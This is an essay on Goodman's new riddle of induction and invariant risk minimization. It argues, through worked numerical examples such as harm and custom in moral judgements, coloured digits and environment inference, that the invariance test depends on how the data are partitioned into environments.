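# Goodman's riddle and the choice of environments: whether invariance can pick out genuine moral features

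## Goodman's riddle and the invariance test

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about which descriptions of past cases can carry over to new ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed it in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The invariance test is a much newer statistical method for a related problem. It checks whether a property's link to an outcome holds across separate groups of cases, and is meant to separate properties that predict the outcome in general from those that predict it only in the data at hand.

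Suppose some property of actions, such as causing pain to a person without their consent, predicts which actions people call wrong. The property might track wrongness itself, or just the habits of the people surveyed. A common proposal for telling these apart is to compare cultures, contexts or datasets, and to conclude that the property tracks something real if its link to the judgement is the same in all of them. Whether this works depends on how someone has divided up the cases, and such divisions raise much the same problem that Goodman found with descriptions.

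### Grue and green

Goodman pointed out that only some generalizations gain support from their instances. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does. But learning that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so form can't be what makes the first one good.

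To show how deep the difficulty goes, Goodman invented a predicate. Fix some future moment t. Call a thing *early* if somebody examines it before t, and *late* if nobody does. Then:

- a thing is **grue** if it is early and green, or late and blue;
- a thing is **bleen** if it is early and blue, or late and green.

A stone doesn't have to change colour at t to be grue. A grue emerald examined before t is green and stays green, and one not examined before t was blue all along.

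Suppose a gemologist has examined 1,000 emeralds before t and recorded each one as green, in entries such as "emerald 17 is green". An emerald examined before t is green exactly if it is grue, so the gemologist could replace "green" with "grue" in every entry without writing anything false or losing any information. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, sets two arguments side by side, one from 1,000 premises about green emeralds to "all emeralds are green", and the other from 1,000 premises about grue emeralds to "all emeralds are grue". If support for a generalization comes from its instances, the two conclusions have equal support. But the green conclusion implies that the first emerald dug up after t will be green, while the grue conclusion implies that it will be blue. Changing the value of t, or replacing blue with red, yields as many other rival predicates as one likes.

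The obvious reply is that grue is a cheat, because its definition mentions a particular time. Rudolf Carnap, a leading philosopher of the logic of science, made a version of this reply in 1947: predicates fit for induction should be purely qualitative, with no reference to particular times or places. Goodman's answer was to run the definitions backwards. Imagine people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. They would explain ours like this:

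- a thing is **green** if it is early and grue, or late and bleen;
- a thing is **blue** if it is early and bleen, or late and grue.

These definitions are correct. A green thing is grue if it is early and bleen if it is late, and only green things meet either half of the first definition. In that language, green is defined by reference to t, while grue is not. So anyone who rejects grue because its definition refers to a time has assumed that English is the right language to start from, which was the point at issue.

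Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if people can properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. Nobody in the debate seriously doubts that green is projectible and grue is not. Goodman used the example to ask what makes the difference. His own answer, which a later section discusses, was based on which predicates people have a record of using.

The problem has a direct counterpart in machine learning. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) likens questions that now face researchers in that field to Goodman's, and Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a small example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A neural network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. It might learn the intended rule, or it might learn one that gives the intended answer when the pixel is red and the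 opposite answer when it is yellow. The pixel's colour plays the same role as t in the definition of grue, since both rules fit every training photograph and disagree only when the pixel is yellow.

### Environments and the invariance condition

If every training photograph has a red corner, we can't tell the two rules apart by studying those photographs. A second batch taken under other conditions would help, and the invariance test starts with such a batch.

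*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pasture and most of the camels stand in desert, so the program can score well by relying on the background. It then misclassifies a cow photographed on a beach. Each photograph is a case, and the animal in it is the outcome. Anything the program computes from a photograph to predict the animal is a *feature*. A green background is a *spurious feature*, meaning one that predicts the outcome in the data at hand but would fail to do so where circumstances change.

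Suppose the photographs come from two countries. Each country is an *environment*, and the division of the photographs by country is a *partition*. In the paper's example, 80% of the cow photographs from the first country show green pasture, compared with 90% from the second. Suppose also that each country supplies 100 photographs of cows and 100 of camels, and that 20 of the camels stand on grass in the first country and 10 in the second. Then 80 of the 100 photographs with grass from the first country show cows, compared with 90 of the 100 from the second. Grass is a good clue to cows in both countries, but its reliability differs between them.

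Another feature is the absence of a visible hump. If the camera angle hides the hump of 5 camels in every 100, then in a set of 100 cow pictures and 100 camel pictures, 105 show no hump, and 100 of those show cows. The clue is imperfect, but it is right about 95% of the time in both countries.

The general condition is

E[Y | F = f, e₁] = E[Y | F = f, e₂], for every value f and every pair of environments e₁ and e₂.

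Here Y is the outcome (1 for a cow, 0 for a camel), F is the feature, and E stands for an average. The condition requires that, for each value of the feature, the cases with that value have the same average outcome in every environment where that value occurs. A feature that meets the condition is an *invariant feature*, and it *passes* under that partition. Having no hump passes. A green background fails because the average outcome for cases with one is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in another.

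Whether a feature passes the test can depend on how common the outcome is in each environment, so a failure doesn't prove that the feature is spurious. If the second country supplied 300 cows instead of 100 and everything else stayed the same, 300 of its 305 humpless pictures would show cows, about 98%. The hump would then fail the test, although nothing about camels or cameras had changed.

The condition also compares only averages. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, points out that this is strictly weaker than requiring the whole distribution of outcomes to match. The two requirements are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes, but the difference could matter a good deal for graded moral judgements. If everyone in one culture rates an act 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, while another culture splits evenly between 1 and 7, the two cultures have the same average despite judging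 the act very differently.

### Where the test came from

The modern form of the test comes from work on cause and effect. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that the relation between an outcome and the full set of its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the rest of the system. If a set leaves out a cause or includes an effect of the outcome, the relation may change. The method tries every set of candidate variables, keeps the sets whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, and reports only the variables that all the remaining sets share. Under the method's assumptions, this caution keeps the chance of reporting a variable that isn't a cause below a limit chosen in advance, but it often leaves the list short or empty. With only one environment, the list is always empty in principle,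 because there is nothing to compare.

Economists had used the same idea for decades. Peters and colleagues link it to "autonomy" in Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 work. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, connect it with natural experiments, in which circumstances provide a comparison that researchers would otherwise have to set up in a laboratory. Their example is a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, so the two states could serve as environments for studying how wages affect employment.

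These methods need a list of meaningful variables, which a photograph doesn't come with. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimization, which trains a model to build its own features and penalizes features that break the condition above. They tested it on handwritten digits labelled low or high. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape could predict its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. A model with ordinary training relied mostly on colour, and its accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1% on the test. The model trained with the invariance penalty scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test.

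That is a striking recovery, but the setting was built so that colour was the only thing to remove. Results elsewhere are weaker. Patel, summarizing earlier comparisons, writes that gains over ordinary training are often not reproducible. Patel also proves that several candidates usually pass the test, even with unlimited data. If no environment has altered how an outcome's direct causes produce it, the set of those causes passes, and so does the larger set formed by adding any variable that isn't one of the outcome's effects.

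### Grue under the test

Grue now looks easy to deal with. Suppose the cases are gemstones and the outcome is whether a stone is an emerald (1) or a sapphire (0). All the emeralds are green and all the sapphires are blue. One environment contains 100 emeralds and 100 sapphires from before t, and the other contains 100 of each from after t.

| Feature | Emeralds among early stones with the feature | Emeralds among late stones with the feature |
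|---|---|---|
| Green | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Grue | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Green passes. Grue fails as badly as a feature can, since the grue stones are all emeralds before t and all sapphires after it.

What makes this attractive as an answer to Goodman is that it never asks how anyone defined the feature. The test counts stones. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would call the green stones "early and grue, or late and bleen", and would still find 100 emeralds out of 100 in both columns. Goodman's reversal of the definitions therefore gets no grip on the result, at least as long as everyone agrees on the outcome to predict. (A person who wanted to predict whether a stone is "an early emerald or a late sapphire" would see grue pass and green fail.)

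The invariance test adds very little for strict generalizations, since a single green emerald from after t refutes "all emeralds are grue" without any talk of environments. The test is more useful for tendencies, which no single case can refute. In the *pooled data*, meaning all the photographs together with the country labels removed, 170 of the 200 green pictures show cows. One camel on grass does not count against this 85% tendency, and its instability shows only when we separate the photographs by country. Features that predict moral judgements nearly always do so only as tendencies.

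But this result depends on the environments in the table lying on either side of t. In Goodman's own version t is still to come, so every stone anyone has seen is early. Grue and green pick out the same early stones, so grue passes whenever green does, however the stones are divided. Even including late stones doesn't guarantee that grue fails. Suppose instead that two mines each supplied 100 emeralds and 100 sapphires, 75 of each kind early and 25 late, and that the gemologist sorts the stones by mine. At each mine, 75% of the grue stones are emeralds, and so are 25% of the stones that aren't grue. These percentages are the same at both mines, so grue passes, as does green.

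The methods don't determine how to divide data into environments. Peters and colleagues assume for most of their argument that the set of environments is "given and fixed". *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose leading example is a set of hospitals, describes environments as "fixed by the study design". Arjovsky and colleagues likewise assume that the data arrive in separate environments, and they warn against creating environments carelessly when the data lack them. Two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can create spurious links and destroy the invariance the researcher hoped to find.

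The hospitals, like New Jersey and Pennsylvania, were already separate before the study began, so it is easy to forget that using that division was a choice. The gemstones do not come already divided, so someone has to decide to divide them at t, when they could just as well be divided by mine, weight or day of the week. The invariance condition applies only after that decision.

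## How the partition decides which feature passes

Nobody takes grue seriously, so it was easy to see which way of dividing the gemstones gave the right answer. This is harder to see with moral features, because both candidates may be ordinary and we may not know beforehand which ought to pass.

### Harm and custom

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a numerical example in which changing the partition switches which of two abstract features, X₁ and X₂, passes. For illustration, X₁ can stand for "harms someone" and X₂ for "breaks a custom", but the numbers don't come from a survey of moral judgements.

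Imagine 10,000 acts, half of which people judge wrong. Harm *matches* the judgement if an act harms someone and people judge it wrong, or if it harms nobody and they don't. Custom matches in the same way, depending on whether the act breaks custom. Half of the acts come from the north of a country and half from the south. Half date from the 1990s and half from the 2010s.

| | All acts | North | South | 1990s | 2010s |
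|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 6,375 | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 |
| Only harm matches | 1,125 | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 |
| Only custom matches | 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 |
| Neither matches | 375 | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 |
| **Harm matches, total** | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| **Custom matches, total** | 85% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

A researcher who sorts the acts by region finds that harm matches 75% of the time in both environments, while custom's rate rises from 80% to 90%, so harm passes and custom fails. A second researcher sorts the same acts by decade and finds that custom matches 85% of the time in both environments, while harm's rate drops from 80% to 70%, so custom passes and harm fails. People judge half the acts to be wrong in every column, and in every cell to within one act, so neither failure comes from a difference in how common that judgment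 is.

Harm matches 75% of the acts where custom matches (6,375 of 8,500) and 75% of those where custom doesn't (1,125 of 1,500). So we can divide acts between two environments according to whether custom matches, and harm's rate will stay at 75% in both. For the region columns, we send an act to the north with probability 8/17 if custom matches and 2/3 if it doesn't. For the decades, we send an act to the 1990s with probability 8/15 if harm matches and 2/5 if it doesn't, which keeps custom's rate at 85% in each decade.

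Such figures can arise without anyone deliberately sorting the acts. The region columns would result if people everywhere responded to harm in the same way and customs then developed to match their judgements, more closely in the south than in the north. The decade columns would result if people judged by custom in both decades and then came to see harm in whatever they already judged wrong, more readily in the 1990s. Lin and colleagues set up their two versions in this way, with one feature influencing the outcome and the other following from it.

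Harm and custom combined are not invariant under either partition. Of the acts that both harm someone and break a custom, people judge about 92% to be wrong in the north and 96% in the south. The shares are 96% in the 1990s and 93% in the 2010s. A researcher who wants an invariant feature therefore has to give up either harm or custom.

### Partitions made to order

Region and decade are at least reasonable ways to sort acts, but the invariance condition doesn't require a reasonable partition, and less reasonable ones can give any verdict one likes on whether a feature passes. The next table shows the share of acts with each feature that people judge wrong in each of the two environments. The acts without the feature lead to the same verdicts on which features pass.

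| Partition | Harmful acts | Custom-breaking acts | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By region | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% | Harm |
| By decade | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% | Custom |
| By coin toss | 75%, 75% | 85%, 85% | Both |
| By the judgement itself | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | Neither |
| By whether harm matches the judgement | 100%, 0% | 85%, 85% | Custom |

A coin toss, like the random halves in the previous section, passes everything apart from small chance differences. Sorting by the judgement has the opposite effect. One environment then contains only acts that people judge wrong, and the other contains none, so no feature can have the same average outcome in both. (A feature that predicted the judgement perfectly would escape, because none of its values would occur in both environments.)

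The last row is closest to Goodman's riddle. Part A contains the 7,500 acts where harm matches the judgement, and part B contains the 2,500 where it doesn't. Custom matches the judgement in 6,375 of the acts in part A and 2,125 of those in part B, which is 85% each time, so it passes. Harm matches in every act in A and none in B, so it fails. The feature "harms someone and is in part A, or harms nobody and is in part B" is built like grue, with the two parts in place of early and late. It matches the judgement in all 10,000 cases, so it passes too. But it is useless for judging a new act, because we would have to know the judgement already to tell which part the act belongs in.

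A rule against building partitions from the outcome, which a later section examines, would exclude this partition and the split by judgement, but it wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose one town supplies 70% of the harmful acts and 30% of the harmless ones, and another town supplies the rest. This division ignores people's judgements. People judge 75% of the harmful acts wrong in both towns, so harm passes. They judge about 89% of the custom-breaking acts wrong in one town and 79% in the other, so custom fails. If the towns differ instead in how many custom-breaking acts they supply, in the same proportions, custom passes and harm fails, because people judge 84% of the harmful acts wrong in one town and 63% in the other.

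### What the pooled data leave open

The two researchers cannot settle their disagreement by going back to the pooled data, because they already share those data, which are the 10,000 acts in the first column of the first table. Lin and colleagues prove that the difficulty goes well beyond this example.

Their Theorem 1 concerns data that someone has gathered from several environments and mixed together without environment labels. It assumes that certain features, X_v, produce the outcome Y together with random noise that is independent of them. Other features, X_s, are spurious. The learner sees some combination X of the two kinds which loses no information about either. The theorem also requires that P(X_s, Y) isn't zero, a condition that ordinary data meet. Then there is always another pair, X_v′ and X_s′, such that:

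- X_v′ differs from X_v and includes at least part of X_s;
- X_v′ and X_s′, with suitable noise, generate exactly the same pooled distribution P(X, Y).

Lin and colleagues call X_v the "invariant" features, meaning the direct causes of the outcome, regardless of the partition. They acknowledge that the field has no single definition of the term. Under their definition, the theorem shows that pooled data alone can't reveal which features are invariant.

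The proof swaps the two kinds of feature. One can build up a joint distribution in any order, so in the example

P(custom) × P(judgement | custom) × P(harm | judgement, custom) = P(harm, custom, judgement).

Suppose half of 10,000 acts break a custom. The judgement is then set to match custom 85% of the time, and harm is set to match the judgement 75% of the time. Both match in 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of cases, or 6,375 acts, and the other three counts are also correct. Starting from harm gives the same four counts. If the outcome has several causes, the proof replaces only one of them with the spurious features.

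More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the theorem is about the whole distribution, not a sample from it. The theorem no longer applies once each act has an environment label. Lin and colleagues note that invariant risk minimization, the training method from the previous section, would then pick out X₁ in their first version and X₂ in their second. The proof only reverses the roles of the features in the pooled data and doesn't construct environments to match. The example with the towns supplies them. If acts are sorted into environments by custom, custom passes and harm fails whenever custom carries some information about the judgement that harm doesn't.

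Chen, Bian and colleagues prove a similar result for graphs (networks of linked parts, such as molecules) in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023). In their example, one part of each graph fails to match the outcome 20% of the time in both environments. Another part fails to match it 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. Both parts fail 20% of the time in the pooled data, so swapping them leaves that data unchanged, and every method that learns from it must go wrong in one of the two cases.

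To get round this, Chen and colleagues assume that the two parts never tie and that the same one predicts better in every environment. They write that this also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. The assumption does exclude ties, but custom predicts better than harm in the north, the south, the 1990s and the 2010s, so the harm-and-custom numbers satisfy it whichever feature is spurious. A learner would still need to know whether to distrust the stronger or the weaker predictor. Chen and colleagues supply this information through an extra model, which has to be sensitive to the features that shift.

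The same goes for a later positive result. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* that, under certain conditions on the data, a partition can be learned from attributes that are independent of the outcome. In the example, region and decade are both independent of the judgement, so the other conditions would have to decide between them.

### The argument in steps

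The example suggests a general argument:

1. A feature is invariant only relative to a partition.
2. A partition is itself a predicate of cases.
3. Rival partitions of the same cases can pass rival features.
4. The pooled data don't favour one of these partitions over another.
5. So a pass is a reason to trust a feature in new cases only if the partition is projectible, and the invariance test can't establish that it is.

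Premise 1 follows from the invariance condition, which has no meaning without environments to compare. Adding even one environment can change which features pass. Wu and colleagues simulated data with two features, and across two environments both the first feature by itself and the two features together passed. When they added a third environment, only the first feature still passed in one simulation, and only the pair did in another.

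Theorems about when a set of environments is good enough assume that somebody has already chosen the environments. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), recovering the invariant features is statistically impossible if the environments aren't diverse enough. One of its sufficient conditions for recovery is that every spurious component shows up in some difference between environments. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) likewise requires that adding a spurious predictor produce a relation that varies between environments. Dividing by decade doesn't expose custom this way, because custom's rate is 85% in both decades. If custom is spurious, decade is a poor choice, but we would have to know that custom is spurious before we could say so.

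Premise 2 connects the test to Goodman. "Comes from the north" applies to some acts and not others, just as "is green" applies to some stones. Kowalenko (2011), in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction*, shows that Goodman's concern was broader than predictions from the past to the future. As early as 1946, Goodman described induction as projecting characteristics from one realm of objects into another. Going from past to future cases is one way of doing that, and going from two regions to a third is another, so his concern applies here even though a partition only sorts the cases in hand.

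The example establishes premise 3, and Theorem 1 supports premise 4, but the step to the conclusion needs more defence. The dispute is about the next place or period. Everyone accepts that, among the 10,000 acts, harm matched 75% of the time in both regions and custom matched 85% of the time in both decades. In their tests, Lin and colleagues set the spurious feature to match the outcome only 10% of the time in the new environment. If custom's match rate falls to 10% in the same way, someone who relies on custom will judge 10% of the new acts correctly, and someone who relies on harm will judge about 75% correctly. If harm's rate falls instead, relying on harm gives 10% and relying on custom gives 85%.

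To prefer harm because it passed by region, we have to expect new cases to differ from old ones as the south differs from the north, not as the 2010s differ from the 1990s. Calling the region partition projectible means that this expectation is justified. We can't establish that from the two region columns, because the decade columns support the opposite expectation equally well.

### Testing the partition

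We might also test the region partition by keeping it only if it gives the same result across different groups of acts, but then we have to decide on the groups.

Suppose two survey teams collected the acts, each taking 2,500 from each region. If each team took its acts at random, harm will pass by region in both teams' data, but custom will also pass by decade, so this check doesn't favour either partition. Now suppose the acts were divided between the teams differently. In the first team's data, harm matches 2,000 of the northern acts (80%) and 1,750 of the southern ones (70%), and in the second team's data these numbers are swapped. Harm still matches 3,750 acts in each region overall, so it passes by region when we take all the acts together, even though it fails by region within each team's data.

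Whether the region partition passes the test therefore depends on the second division. If we test that division with a third one, the same question arises about the third, and so on without end. At some point we have to accept a division for some reason other than that it passed a test.

In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) argues that all reasoning from evidence faces a difficulty of this kind. Take some evidence and two hypotheses, none of which logically settles the others. Titelbaum proves that there is always an adequate language in which swapping certain predicates turns each hypothesis into the other while leaving the evidence unchanged. A rule that treats all predicates alike must then treat the two hypotheses alike. So any rule that favours one hypothesis must count some properties as special before the evidence comes in. Even to use evidence about which properties are special,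 we would need a rule that already counted some as special.

Titelbaum considers three responses to the problem, and each has a counterpart for partitions. People might know without evidence which properties are special, as someone might claim to know that moral judgements should be divided by region. Or the evidence might favour one hypothesis although nobody can tell that it does, in which case a researcher who happened to choose the right partition would have a sound test but couldn't show that it was sound. Titelbaum prefers the third response, that what the evidence favours depends partly on who is weighing it. That may be acceptable for emeralds, but it is awkward for moral features, because comparing environments was supposed to separate what is really wrong from the outlook of particular people.

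### Ordinary underdetermination

A statistician could reply that none of this requires Goodman's riddle. Data often fit several accounts of what causes what, and Lin and colleagues themselves compare their theorem to known limits on discovering causes from data. Harm and custom aren't strange predicates. Unlike green and grue, which agree on every early stone, they differ in the data, since only one of them matches the judgement in 3,250 of the 10,000 acts. Finding out where and when each act took place also looks like an ordinary remedy.

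This is right about the pooled data, where the researcher lacks information and can often get it. But Goodman's problem remains even with that information. For some future moment t, let an act be *northish* if it comes from the north and somebody records it before t, or if it comes from the south and nobody records it before t. All other acts are *southish*. Every act recorded so far is northish if and only if it is northern. The two partitions therefore agree on every recorded act, so harm passes and custom fails under both.

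The two descriptions lead to different predictions for acts recorded after t. Among acts recorded before t, custom has matched 90% of the southern ones, which are also the southish ones, and 80% of the northern ones, which are also the northish ones. A southern act first recorded after t is northish, so its being southern suggests 90% and its being northish suggests 80%. Recording more acts before t can't help, because each new record will fit both descriptions. The researcher knows the region of every act, so no variable is missing, but lacks a reason to use one pair of labels rather than the other for later acts.

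In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) treats the choice among scientific theories that fit the same data as a general form of the riddle, and so would reject the contrast between the two problems. One can rewrite the laws of any theory as the single equation Ξ = 0 by inventing a symbol for the purpose. The advice to prefer the theory with the fewest assumptions is therefore empty until someone says which language to count them in. If that is right, calling the problem underdetermination does not make it a different problem from Goodman's.

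I think the objection succeeds on a narrower point. The harm-and-custom example and Theorem 1 together show that the verdict depends on the partition and that pooled data don't provide one, although the example alone isn't a case of grue and the theorem isn't about projectibility. We need partitions such as northish and southish to show that recording more labels isn't enough.

### Further facts

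Norton (2006) raises a deeper objection in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*. Philosophers had known at least since Hume that a past pattern can continue in many ways. According to Norton, Goodman's new contribution was the symmetry between the definitions of green and grue, which seems to make any evidence for green equally good evidence for grue.

Norton answers that the symmetry holds only when we consider the definitions in isolation. Gems of the same type generally share physical properties such as colour but not grue-like properties, so we can project green and not grue. A critic could rewrite that fact and the rest of science in grue-like terms too. But then no fact that anyone could state would distinguish the two descriptions, and we would have good reason to think that they describe the same world in different words. Norton compares this to a night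 in which every length and duration doubles and every mass halves. Leaving gravity aside, no measurement could reveal the change, so it is natural to say that only the units differ.

In *Random Emeralds*, Neth explains more exactly how background assumptions can break the symmetry. Suppose we are about to examine ten emeralds in random order, and an emerald's colour is independent of when it is examined. Then, for any given number of green and blue stones, every order is equally likely. If t falls after the fifth stone, "all emeralds are grue" requires five green stones followed by five blue ones. That is one of 252 possible orders, so the hypothesis can't have a prior probability above 1/252. "All emeralds are green" isn't subject to this limit. The argument can't be reversed to favour grue, because whether a stone is grue does depend on when it is examined. Neth acknowledges how much the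 argument depends on the independence assumption, which would fail, for instance, if green emeralds tended to lie nearer the surface and so turned up first.

This kind of objection rules out northish and southish. Most of a region's inhabitants stay there from one day to the next and keep most of their customs, so we have good reason to expect southern acts after t to resemble southern acts before it.

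The choice between region and decade is harder. The two accounts lead to different predictions about new places, so they can't be the same facts in different words. We need a further fact to choose between them, and the obvious candidate is a recorded environment label. If the survey file has a column for region, then somebody noted the region of each act independently of how harm and custom would turn out. The label is useful because it separates the region partition from the countless contrived ones that correspond to no column in the file, such as the split by whether harm matches.

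But a file usually has more than one column. Suppose this one records both region and decade, and that the two are unrelated among acts with the same pattern of matches. Sorting by both gives four environments of 2,500 acts:

| | Harm matches | Custom matches |
|---|---|---|
| North, 1990s | 80% | 80% |
| South, 1990s | 80% | 90% |
| North, 2010s | 70% | 80% |
| South, 2010s | 70% | 90% |

Harm passes if we sort by region, custom passes if we sort by decade, and neither passes if we use everything in the file. The region and decade labels are both accurate and both on record, so we can't choose between them by checking whether a label was recorded.

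Lin and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, their method can use an extra recorded variable to find the right features if two conditions hold, and that it can fail if either doesn't. The genuine causes must pass under every partition drawn from the variable, and each spurious feature must fail under at least one. Region meets both conditions if harm is the genuine cause, and decade meets both if custom is. We can't check the conditions without already knowing whether harm or custom is the genuine cause, or something else that bears on it. Chen and colleagues also object that nobody can verify these conditions without further assumptions.

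The further knowledge might be about how regions work, for example that two regions have different customs for historical reasons but that people in both respond to harm in much the same way. Norton would regard relying on such knowledge as normal, because Norton holds that no inference from evidence is good because of its form alone and that each depends on facts about its own subject. Norton agrees that the riddle defeats any account of induction that can't draw on such facts, such as the rule that "some As are B" supports "all As are B" for any predicate B. An invariance test that accepts any partition is the same sort of rule. So Norton's objection leaves the argument's conclusion in place for the test taken alone, but it gives no reason to think that a researcher who brings the right facts to the test will fail.

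This leaves open how the researcher knows those facts. For gems, Norton points to further inductions in gemology and chemistry, and he concedes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that "something like a regress" threatens here too. The regress may be harmless in a mature science, where well-tested facts support one another in many directions and don't all rest on a single set of basic facts. Chemists know a lot about why gems of one type share a colour. To sort moral judgements by region with the same confidence, we would need to know a good deal about what living in a region changes in people and what it doesn't.

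## Searching for a partition, or demanding many

A researcher who doesn't know how living in a region changes people could try to avoid choosing a partition by hand. They could let an algorithm search the data for one, or require a feature to pass under many partitions so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

### Letting an algorithm search

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a search that starts from the pooled data alone. It has three steps:

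1. Train an ordinary model on the pooled data. This is the *reference model*.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and divide the cases into two environments so that it violates the invariance condition as badly as possible. Among cases for which the model makes the same prediction, the average outcome should differ as much as it can between the two environments.
3. Train a new model from scratch, with a penalty for features that aren't invariant across these two environments.

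Ordinary training often produces a model that uses a spurious feature, and the method relies on this. The partition that most exposes that reference model will also expose the spurious feature, so the new model cannot use it.

In the harm-and-custom example, custom matches people's judgements in 85% of the 10,000 acts and harm in 75%. If the reference model relies on custom alone, the search can put the 8,500 acts where custom matches the judgement into one environment and the other 1,500 into a second. Custom then always matches in the first environment and never in the second, which is the largest possible difference. Harm still matches 75% of the time in both, so it passes the invariance test. Creager and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference model uses only a spurious feature, dividing the cases by whether that feature agrees with the outcome gives the largest possible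 violation of invariance.

This partition is of the same kind as the split by whether harm matches the judgement, which came closest to Goodman's riddle in the previous section. It is gerrymandered by design, because the algorithm uses the judgement of each act to assign the act to an environment. Such a partition can still be useful in training if it removes the feature that ought to go. But if the reference model had relied on harm, the same search would have divided the acts by whether harm matches the judgement, and custom would have passed the invariance test.

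The search has a second solution, which puts every act that people judge wrong into one environment and every other act into the other. This separates the judgements just as completely. For a reference model that sorts acts into only two kinds, these two partitions are the only ones that reach the maximum. The search criterion ranks them equally, even though harm passes under one and fails under the other. In a related result, Lin and colleagues prove that when a search can assign cases to environments one by one, as this one can, some partition within its reach makes even the genuine causes of the outcome fail. So a partition isn't good merely because the reference model does badly under it.

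### Coloured digits, forwards and backwards

Creager and colleagues tested their method on the coloured-digit task from the first section, where colour predicts the label better than shape does in training but is usually wrong in the test. They discarded the environment labels before running the search.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.8% |
| Invariance penalty, given environments | 65.5% |
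| Invariance penalty, inferred environments | 68.4% |

A model that relied perfectly on shape would score 75%. The inferred environments beat the given ones by no more than the variation between runs, but even a tie is impressive for a method that never saw the environment labels. One reason it can match them is that colour's reliability differs by only ten percentage points between the given environments, whereas a partition built for the purpose can make it differ by a hundred.

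The success depends on colour being the stronger predictor in the training data. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of labels they flipped at random. Colour stayed about 85% reliable on average, and shape became more reliable as they flipped fewer labels. When they flipped more than 20%, the inferred environments did at least as well as the given ones. Between 10% and 20%, the inferred environments did worse than the given ones but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, ordinary training relied on shape and did well on the test, but environment inference failed. It failed because the reference model already used shape, the right feature, and the search found the partition that made shape look worst.

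When Creager and colleagues substituted a hand-built reference model that used only colour, the method did well at every noise level, so noise in the labels wasn't itself the cause.

Lin and colleagues ran the task in reverse. In their version colour is the right feature. The training environments have the same rates as the decade columns of the harm-and-custom table, with shape in place of harm and colour in place of custom, and shape's rate drops to 10% in the test. Their test accuracies for both versions were:

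| Training method | Shape is the right feature | Colour is the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Invariance penalty, given environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |

The two versions have the same pooled distribution of shape, colour and label. By Lin and colleagues' theorem about pooled data, the search could not distinguish the versions from that distribution alone. It led to a model that relied on shape both times, and in the reversed task that model did far worse than the ordinary one.

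The same pattern appeared in simulations where a spurious feature changed over time. In one, the genuine feature agreed with the outcome 90% of the time and the spurious one about 85% on average. Ordinary training scored 57.3% in the worst test environment, and environment inference scored 16.8%. When Lin and colleagues lowered the genuine feature's rate to 80%, making it the weaker predictor, environment inference raised the score in the worst environment from 25.8% to 49.2%.

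### Toxic comments

One experiment by Creager and colleagues comes closer to moral judgement. The task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. Ordinary models do poorly on comments associated with certain identity groups, so the experiment measures accuracy on the group where a model does worst. Ordinary training scored 61.6%, the method with inferred environments 67.0%, and a method given the groups during training 69.8%. The search for environments therefore gained 5.4 points, compared with 8.2 from using the known groups, and average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

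Two details limit what this result shows. The final training step optimized for accuracy in the worse of the two inferred environments and did not use the invariance penalty, so the result supports the search for groups more than it supports the invariance test. The researchers also tuned every method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on a separate set of comments, which required knowing which comments belonged to which group. Although the search did not use the groups in training, someone had already decided that identity groups were the division that mattered.

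A similar choice came up with photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background is the spurious feature. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, but it worked better with a reference model whose training had stopped early. Creager and colleagues suspect that this is because a network first learns simple features such as background colour. A researcher who stops training early for that reason has decided in advance to distrust simple features.

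Creager and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose a reference model in general remains an open question. They suggest collecting a second set of data that shows the kind of change one expects, and picking a reference model that does much worse on it. This is sensible, but collecting the second set means choosing an environment by hand.

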